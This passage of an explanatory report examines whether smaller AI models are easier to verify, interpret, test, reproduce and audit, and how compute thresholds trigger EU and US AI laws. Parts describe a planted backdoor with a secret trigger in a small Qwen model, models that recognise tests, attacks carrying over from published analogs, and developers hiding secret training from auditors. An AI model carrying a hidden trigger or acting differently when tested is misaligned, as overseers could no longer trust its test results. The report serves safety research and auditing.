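In the first pair, the wider network labelled more images correctly (85.4 percent against 83.5), but the program could prove a smaller share both correct and robust (60.3 percent against 66.0). Smaller networks are therefore somewhat easier to prove things about, at least when the design stays the same, although the second pair shows no difference.

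Verification programs have improved a lot. *Reluplex* (2017) tested an early verifier on the ACAS Xu networks, where checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 problems on those networks with a limit of about two minutes per problem. One of them was Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It came second overall, solving 3,108 problems in the main track against the winner's 3,164. If developers can use AI to build verifiers this good so quickly, the size of network that verifiers can handle may grow faster than it has so far.

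Even with bigger limits, it would still be hard to state what to prove. "No pixel changes by more than this much" is easy to write as mathematics, but "never helps a user build a weapon" is hard. The sentence classifiers come nearest to the second kind of property. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network sorts the lists into two categories. The proof covers only the tiny network, and only the region around rewordings that the researchers generated, so it may not cover a rewording they didn't think of.

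### Guarantees about language models

Some researchers have tried to prove properties of language models directly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They asked whether the model's behaviour would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token. By their calibration, these changes were typically only 3 to 7 percent of the size needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word.

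Certification was harder for the larger, 355-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues could certify 41.1 percent of cases, although a thorough search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9 percent might hold. Each case took about 45 minutes. The bounds for the deeper layers rest partly on sampling, with a safety margin added, so they are less secure than a full proof. The search found no counterexample to any certified result in 450 trials.

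Guarantees are possible for much larger models when the question is narrower. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the probability that a model's response to one exact prompt will be acceptable. Its program explores possible responses token by token, always extending the most likely unfinished one, and a separate program checks whether each finished response is acceptable.

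Suppose the program has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 80 percent and unacceptable ones with a total of 9 percent. The remaining 11 percent is unexplored, so the true probability of an acceptable response is between 80 and 91 percent. If the tester requires 95 percent, the prompt has already failed and the program can stop exploring.

Wadhwa and colleagues used this method on five open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The largest is about 500 times the size of VGG-16. Each step requires running the model once, so a step takes about 17 times as much arithmetic with 70 billion parameters as with 4 billion. The number of steps depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses, so a small model that spreads it widely could need more steps than a large one that concentrates it on a few. Whatever the model's size,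 changing one word of the prompt requires running the whole method again.

### Tracing how a model works

Testers would need to try fewer inputs if they understood how a model reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find this out by examining the network's internal workings. This is difficult because a single unit often takes part in many unrelated tasks. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by having concepts share units.

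Small size can make superposition worse. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which small networks crowd many concepts together, while larger ones gradually give each concept its own direction. A small model has fewer parts to examine, but each part may be harder to interpret.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove the overlap during training. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each unit had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary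 models with the same prediction error.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then copies the type of mark to the end of the text. When Gao and colleagues removed the few nodes in a task's circuit and left the rest of the model unchanged, performance on the task collapsed.

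The model uses another circuit to decide whether to close one bracket or two, averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they found that long lists did make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The same error occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. A tester who tried only typical lists might never have found the fault.

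Understanding a model this way takes a lot of labour and computation. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and each took one researcher about a day, though the tasks were trivial compared with writing a program. They call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. After each training step, the training software sets all but the largest weights to zero, but it still calculates a correction for every weight. If a chip multiplies zeros like any other number, a model with 10 million nonzero weights out of 10 billion takes as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, and more than Qwen3-8B takes.

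The results give only limited support to the idea that small models are easier to understand. When Gao and colleagues made a model bigger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. They had trouble preserving this advantage beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. One of the ordinary models was Pythia-70m, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, so small size alone was not enough to make a model's weights understandable.

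Even a correct account of a mechanism may hold only for the examples that researchers looked at. Earlier work on GPT-2 had identified two attention heads that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues used 60 sentences to check whether each head would keep attending to the same word under tiny changes to the input. They could certify this for one head in all 60 sentences, but for the other in only one sentence. A missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable, but the comparison revealed a difference between the heads that inspecting single sentences had not.

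### Testing behaviour

In practice, most testers give a model tasks and score what it does. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 independent requests, even if the model never fails in testing. This is because a model with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The number of requests is the same for a model of any size, but the price differs. At the prices of the models in AISI's simulated network attack, 30,000 long runs would cost between $36,000 and $2.6 million. Testers can therefore test cheaper models more thoroughly, although price depends on more than size.

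Wadhwa and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on misuse across a range of model sizes. They tested whether five models, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, would leak private information, write insecure code or produce toxic text. They put the same requests inside many different adversarial instructions and counted an instruction as risky if the probability of a bad response was too high. For each model on each task, at least 42 percent of the instructions were risky, with 95 percent confidence. None of the models resisted misuse well, but because 42 percent is a minimum across all of them, it doesn't show whether the larger ones resisted better.

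Their results also suggest that ordinary testing can miss many risky prompts. With the same budget, their method identified up to 7.6 times as many as one that simply sampled responses. A test can easily miss a harmful answer that appears once in a few hundred attempts, but an attacker can keep trying until it appears.

Small models are less reliable on ordinary work, and in the Stanford-led study they failed on more than a quarter of everyday requests. Low ability also makes safety results harder to interpret. A model that doesn't help with an attack may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. If it failed, it may succeed once someone improves it.

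A small model can make several attempts with the computation that a large one uses on one, so a test that allows only one attempt would badly understate what an attacker could do with the small model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit to its ability. They point out that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. For a small open-weight model, a realistic test would also include versions that users have retrained.

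Some models can tell a test from ordinary use. This may be less of a problem with small models, because noticing the signs of a test takes some skill and weaker models are probably worse at it, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. Small models can still have hidden behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, in a Qwen model of only 0.5 billion parameters. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have passed the model as safe.

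### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Researchers deliberately plant faults in models to test whether their methods can detect or remove them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these models, called "model organisms", to the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use before testing a treatment on people. The main doubt is that methods that work on these models may fail on other AI systems, just as many treatments that work in mice fail in humans.

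Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a small "analog" with between 0.5 and 5 percent as many parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means 5 billion to 50 billion. The company would give the analog a similar design, train it on the same data, and then distil the large model into it. It would publish the analog's weights within one to three months of releasing the large model, along with a general description of the data. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the original.

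Most of the direct evidence concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal signals to make some behaviour more or less likely. In the backdoor experiment, a small network translated a vector from the 0.5-billion-parameter model so that it also worked on two larger models. The trigger had worked almost every time in those models, but with the translated vector it worked less than 5 percent of the time. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and toxicity, translated vectors usually came within 5 to 10 percent of the success of vectors made for the larger model. A separate group moved vectors from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, with similar success.

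These are good results, but the differences in size are much smaller than the proposal needs.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor removal | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion and 3 billion | 3 to 6 |
| Steering Llama models | 1 billion and 3 billion | 8 billion | 3 to 8 |
| The proposed analogs | 0.5 to 5 percent of the frontier model | Frontier model | 20 to 200 |

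Upadhyay and colleagues also cite evidence that models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters represent words in very similar ways. This evidence covers a wider range of sizes, but models that represent words alike can still behave differently. Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal, also led the backdoor experiment, so replication by other groups at larger sizes would help.

The estimated cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters is $92,759. This looks far too low if the company has to train it on the same data as the large model, because the estimate allows 5,700 chip-hours, enough for only about 100 billion tokens by the usual formula. Training Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens cost roughly $3.8 million. Even that is less than 1 percent of the cost of a run like Grok 4's, so expense is a weak objection to the proposal.

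A stronger objection is that some behaviour may appear only in large models. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this and say that research on transferring safety methods between model sizes is still at an early stage. They expect abilities to grow smoothly with size, which would make small models a good guide. But small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task, so tests on a small model can still miss what a larger one can do. If a small model gets each step of a harmful 50-step task right 90 percent of the time, a tester who ran it 100 times would have about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. A large model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would succeed in most attempts.

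The hacking ability that closed models gained in their April 2026 jump is probably one ability that a smaller analog would lack. AISI was unsure that even open-weight models would match it, and those are far closer to the frontier than an analog would be. The ability to recognise tests may be another, and testing an analog that lacked it wouldn't reveal that the original model had it.

Upadhyay and colleagues want analogs to be small enough to lack the frontier model's full abilities, so that publishing them is safe and doesn't hurt the company's sales. But an analog that can't do something dangerous is a poor subject for studying how a model does it. Analogs would be more useful for studying faults that already appear at small sizes, such as toxic language or a planted backdoor.

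Attacks, like safety methods, may carry over from one model to another. The bracket trick that Gao and colleagues discovered in a sparse model also fooled ordinary ones, and an attacker could use a published analog to look for weaknesses in the original. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release and allow up to three months for it. The company would have one advantage over attackers because it can test a proposed fix on the original model's internal signals, which outsiders can't see. For the same reason, outside researchers would still depend on the company to learn whether their methods work on the model people use.

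## Whether smaller systems are easier to reproduce and audit

Repeating the training of a small language model can cost less than $100, while repeating the largest known run would cost at least $500 million. But outsiders can't repeat even a cheap run if the developer keeps the data or the code secret. An auditor with access to a developer's records can check a sample of the training instead of repeating all of it, though researchers have mostly tested this on models with 2 billion parameters or fewer.

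### Rerunning, replicating and auditing

A researcher can rerun an experiment with the same code and data to check whether the result is the same, or replicate it independently by looking for the same finding with different code, data or hardware. An auditor checks whether a developer trained a particular model as it claims, for example without exceeding a compute limit or using texts about how to make weapons.

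An independent replication may expose mistakes in the original code that a rerun would repeat. Neither is a good way to catch a developer who lies about the training data. If a developer secretly trained a model on extra code for breaking into computers, a rerun on the declared data might produce a model with almost the same benchmark scores, and nobody would notice the omission.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that compares language models with brain data, can be reproduced from three starting points. Recalculating the statistics from the published results takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Recomputing those results from the trained models requires a graphics chip. Retraining a model takes 10 to 11 hours on one Nvidia A40 chip, plus up to 6 hours to prepare the text, and the results differ slightly from one device to another.

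### Missing data and code

Developers choose which details of a training run to publish. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, but the guide doesn't give the number of training tokens. For Z.ai's GLM-4.5, it lists 23 trillion tokens but no chips or hours. An outsider needs both the token count and the chip-hours for even a simple check. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, has both, with 6.1 trillion tokens and about 1.376 million H100-hours. By the usual formula, the chips ran at about 24 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is within the normal range, so the figures are at least consistent.

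Some researchers publish instructions for training a model but not the model itself. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with public instructions and results for 48 training runs of one kind of network, but the team had clearance to release only the weights of its 16 transformers. Anyone who wants to examine those 48 models has to train them first.

A fully open release contains everything needed to rerun the training. The Allen Institute published the code, data, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for the earlier OLMo 2 models, which are described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

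### What a rerun costs

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open models from the non-profit EleutherAI. That paper and *Olmo 3* (2025) both report how much chip time their training runs took. The table uses a price of $2 for every chip-hour, although EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on older A100 chips.

| | Parameters | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest Pythia model in the list | 70 million | 510 | $1,000 |
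| Mid-sized Pythia model | 1 billion | 4,830 | $9,700 |
| Largest Pythia model | 12 billion | 72,300 | $145,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 1.376 million | $2.75 million |
| Grok 4 | Not published | 250 to 562 million | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |

A rerun costs less than the original project because it doesn't have to repeat the original team's mistakes. The Pythia team trained its whole family of models on two versions of the data and then had to retrain them all, which took 544,280 chip-hours in total. Training the family once on one version takes 136,070. The Olmo 3 figure covers the 56 days from the start of training to the first finished reasoning model. Olmo 3.1 had another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which adds about $226,000.

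Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, is larger still. *Apertus* (2025) credits the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's Alps machine, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) points readers to the public training code. By the cost formula, training a model of this size costs about $0.9 million in chip time per trillion tokens. A rerun would cost about $6 million with Olmo 3's token count and about $34 million with Qwen3-8B's.

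The price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By March, Karpathy's project had cut the time to about two hours, or roughly $48.

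Karpathy independently replicated GPT-2's ability using newer data, methods and chips, rather than rerunning the original training. His result confirms that a model of this kind can reach that score, but it can't confirm what OpenAI did in 2019.

### Why identical runs drift apart

Even someone with the data, the code and the money may end up with a different model, because computer arithmetic depends on the order of the steps. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a chip rounds 100,000,001 back down to 100,000,000. In 32-bit numbers, therefore:

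(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training software adds up long lists of numbers by splitting them among many parts of a chip and then combining the partial sums. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fast version of a common attention program lets each part add its partial sum as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which part finishes first.

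Parallel work doesn't always make results vary between runs. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a test program multiplies the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and gets identical results every time. The order of the calculations can change if the software combines parts of the work as they finish, or if it divides the work differently, as it may on another type of chip or with another number of chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical models from repeated runs on one type of Nvidia chip, but different models across three types.

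The differences spread because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. A rounding difference changes the parameters slightly, which changes the next measurement of the error and therefore the next correction. If every step magnified the difference by 1 percent, a difference of one part in 100 million would grow to the size of the original number in about 1,850 steps, far fewer than the 143,000 steps used to train the Pythia models.

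Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but later changes had much less effect. This should help an auditor who restarts a run from a late checkpoint.

Rounding differences can also make a training run fail. In reinforcement learning, one program calculates the probability of each token as the model writes an answer, and another recalculates it when updating the model. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters this way. The two programs divided their work differently, so rounding gave them slightly different probabilities. The model's accuracy on a mathematics contest fell from 34.3 percent to 2.2 percent by step 300. When the researchers removed the mismatch, the model kept improving.

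### What it costs to fix the order

Developers can make chips add numbers in a fixed order, but the chips then spend time waiting for one another. *OVIG* (2026) says exact replay is hard to use with training software tuned for speed. *Verde* (2025) introduces a library of operations that give identical results on different chips. Srivastava and colleagues instead calculate in 64 bits, round to 32, and record which way the first chip rounded in close cases so that a second chip can round the same way.

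Zhu and colleagues avoid adding decimal fractions across chips. Where they can, they have each chip calculate complete outputs, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere they convert the partial sums to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order.

| | What becomes identical | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qiang and colleagues, before their improvement | Repeated runs of one attention program | Up to 37.9 percent less speed in the backward pass |
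| *Verde* | Training on different chips | About 60 percent extra for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training on three types of chip | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time |
| Older methods tested by Zhu and colleagues | The two programs in reinforcement learning | Up to 91 percent of training speed |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same two programs | 0.98 to 1.04 times the usual step time |

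The overheads apply to different parts of training, so the table does not rank the methods. Qiang and colleagues used better scheduling to make the fixed-order attention program up to 1.28 times faster, but attention is only part of a run. Zhu and colleagues' result is the most encouraging because it covers 30-billion-parameter models spread over many chips, with almost no overhead. They did not test whether two different types of chip would produce the same results, which an auditor with other hardware would need.

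### Different parameters, similar scores

Most scientific claims hold despite small differences in arithmetic. The Allen Institute trained its first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on a cluster of AMD chips and once on a cluster of Nvidia chips. *OLMo* (2024) reports nearly identical test results after 2 trillion tokens, although the two runs also differed slightly in how much text they processed per step.

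Fully open models let other researchers repeat the training with changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new random seeds for each. A seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training text, so these runs differed by far more than rounding errors.

Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, defined as

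κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

and found values of about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25 percent of questions. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they give the same answer on 62.5 percent. Two models can therefore have the same score and still make different mistakes, which matters to a hospital or bank that has tested only one of them.

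Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in their training error and unusual final scores. A researcher who had trained only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Small models have an advantage here because researchers can repeat the training many times. Ten runs of the largest Pythia model would take 723,000 chip-hours, or about $1.4 million, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked computing power. Another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but did not publish the intermediate checkpoints, so others can't build on that work.

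### How an auditor could check a training record

An auditor can't reliably tell from tests on a finished model whether a developer trained it on a particular text, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a record of their data, code and settings. The signature shows that nobody altered the record later, but the developer could have signed a false one.

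Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. An auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the text that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Rounding means that the two won't match exactly, so the auditor accepts the segment if

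distance between the two results ÷ distance the parameters moved < a small tolerance

Checking a few segments is enough to catch widespread cheating. If a fraction f of the segments is false, k random checks find at least one false segment with a probability of about 1 − (1 − f)^k. If an auditor reruns ten segments from a run of 1,000, the chance of catching a developer who faked 300 is 97 percent. The chance falls to 65 percent for 100 false segments and to 1 percent for a single one.

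The number of segments to check depends on the fraction that is false, not on the length of the run. Saving checkpoints more often makes each segment shorter, so an audit takes less computation. But one checkpoint of a very large model can take up terabytes. To save space, *SciCheck* (2026) proposes that the developer publish a digital fingerprint of the checkpoints, let a random draw select the segments to check, and then delete the rest. Because the draw happens after the fingerprint is public, the developer can't prepare only the segments that will be checked.

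### Catching a developer who cheats

A dishonest developer could train a model on forbidden data in secret, attach the end of that run to the beginning of a legitimate one, and present the two as a single run. Only the join would be false, so ten random checks would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour testing every segment with methods that need little compute.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a test of this kind. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For each segment, the auditor takes a small sample of the declared text and measures

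average error on text kept out of training − error on the declared text

This difference should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or not trained on the text. With a 1 percent sample of the text, the new tests take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and simulated several kinds of fraud. Their tests exposed joined runs, invented checkpoints and missing data. They also tried the memory test on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, which was possible because EleutherAI had published the exact order of the training text. The effect became clearer as the models got larger, which is a good sign for audits of models larger than those tested.

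The memory test can't reveal secret extra data, since the auditor doesn't know what text to look for. Rerunning the right segment did reveal it, even when the researchers had added only 5 percent from a different source. But a developer could still hide a modest amount in a few segments, and that may be enough to plant a backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training text in advance. This is a serious gap for frontier models, because their developers put more and more of their effort into that stage.

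If an auditor can reproduce the developer's numbers exactly, the audit doesn't need to allow a margin of error, which someone cheating could exploit. In the scheme that Srivastava and colleagues designed, the auditor reruns the whole training and compares fingerprints of the checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, a binary search finds the first mismatch in about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to examine only the short stretch of training just before that mismatch. They achieved exact matches for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million, but left training across many chips for later work.

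A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust an auditor. But Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for a network with about 10 million parameters, while their own method took 6 seconds on a similar task. More recently, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combined quick behavioural tests with occasional reruns on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs spread over several chips. This is progress, but the largest of these models is only a quarter of the size of Qwen3-8B.

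### One percent of a very large run

The cost of rerunning 1 percent of a training run depends on the size of the original run. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| | Qwen3-8B | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full training run | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 percent of the run | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cost of rerunning 1 percent | $38,000 | $11 million |
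| Time on 1,000 data-centre chips | 19 hours | Almost eight months |

Checking 1 percent of Grok 4's run would take more computation than all of DeepSeek-V3's training, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A government or the developer could pay $11 million, but few universities or non-profits could. The auditor also needs hardware similar enough to reproduce the segments, as Choi and colleagues point out, and a developer may use chips that nobody else can buy.

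Even a perfect audit of the final run reveals little about the rest of the project, such as the training of a teacher model. Casper and colleagues propose recording the costs of that other work in itemised accounts, which regulators could inspect much as they inspect a company's finances.

### Size or openness

Comparing a small closed model with larger open ones helps separate the effects of size from those of openness. A company might offer an 8-billion-parameter model only through its own servers. Qwen3-8B is about the same size but has public weights, while Olmo 3 has four times as many parameters and is fully open.

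| Can an outsider... | Closed 8-billion-parameter model | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat a benchmark test? | Only while the company offers the same version | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for the test questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Rerun the training? | No | No | Yes, for about $2.75 million |
| Rerun a sample of it? | Only with the company's help | Only with Qwen's help | Yes, about $28,000 for 1 percent |

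How easily a system can be reproduced and audited depends mostly on whether its training data and code are available. Rerunning a sample of Olmo 3's training costs less than rerunning the same share of Qwen3-8B's, because Qwen3-8B used about six times as many tokens. Size matters more once the data and code are available, because it affects who can afford a full rerun and how many times they can repeat it.

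Distillation can make a small model harder to reproduce than its size suggests. If the developer trained it on answers from a closed model, an outsider needs those answers as well as the small model's code. The closed model's owner may forbid publishing the answers, or may have withdrawn the version that generated them.

Developers who publish everything also give up control of the model. For those who won't, Shavit suggests that the developer and the auditor run the checks on a cluster they both trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer's data and weights would stay secret, and a regulator with the money and enough suitable chips could audit a closed model of any size. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor's report.

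## Laws triggered by the size of a training run

Much of the law on frontier AI depends on how many operations were used to train a model. A compute threshold is easy to write into a statute and exempts nearly everyone who trains a model. But a developer can build a dangerous model below the threshold, and some models above it are no longer remarkable.

### The laws in December 2026

The European Union sets two thresholds for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider, usually the developer, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25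 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the upper threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

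The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

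The United States has no federal threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and three states have since passed their own laws. The first was *California SB 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows it closely, as does an Illinois law signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

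| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Duties of every developer above the line | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | A short public report on each new model, incident reports | As in California | As in California |
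| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | None | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus registration | As in New York, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The state laws mainly require disclosure. They cover catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the developer for not following it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original law allowed penalties ten times as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.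 The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's law places no duties on companies that only use, host or build products on other developers' models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

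### What goes into the count

A developer whose training run is close to a legal threshold needs to know which computation counts toward it. The state laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The European rules also include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away, but they exclude failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

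Suppose a developer trains a student model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 500 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens for the student, and the developer kept the best 1 trillion.

| | FLOP | EU count | State count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Included | Included |
| Writing the tokens it learned from | 1 × 10^24 | Included | Not mentioned |
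| Writing the discarded tokens | 4 × 10^24 | Included | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^25 | Left out | Not mentioned |

The European total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Publishing all the synthetic text would lower the total to 6 × 10^24 without changing the model, because the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data. The guidelines also accept estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have crossed the threshold.

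When a threshold leaves out the teacher's compute, distillation is an easy way to stay below it. As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The amended Act has no such clause. Even the original version would not have covered a distilled model as cheap as Qwen3-8B, which took about $3.8 million of chip time.

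### Why regulators count operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of these laws in 2024, arguing that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk but the best available first filter. It correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Because only the largest runs exceed a high threshold, small developers don't have to hire lawyers to find out whether the law applies to them.

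The strongest part of the case for laws triggered by the size of a training run is their timing. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP has to reserve chips months ahead, so a regulator can ask about security before training starts. A capability test needs a finished model, and by then a thief could already have stolen the weights.

Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because training runs that large are expensive. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million in chip time and 10^26 about $225 million. A company that can pay for such a run can usually afford to write a safety report. SB 53 states this aim, saying that lawmakers want to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

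Heim and Koessler wanted the compute threshold to trigger scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny to decide what a developer must do. The state laws are close to this, since they mostly require developers to provide information. The AI Act imposes heavier duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold, so a badly set threshold does more harm in Europe.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Sara Hooker, who also doubts the returns on added compute, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better data, distillation and tools can all improve a model with little extra training compute. She recommended a threshold that moves with the compute of other recent models, combined with other measures of risk.

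A threshold can flag a model that poses little danger or miss a dangerous one. Both errors happen if general capability is a fair guide to danger.

| | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

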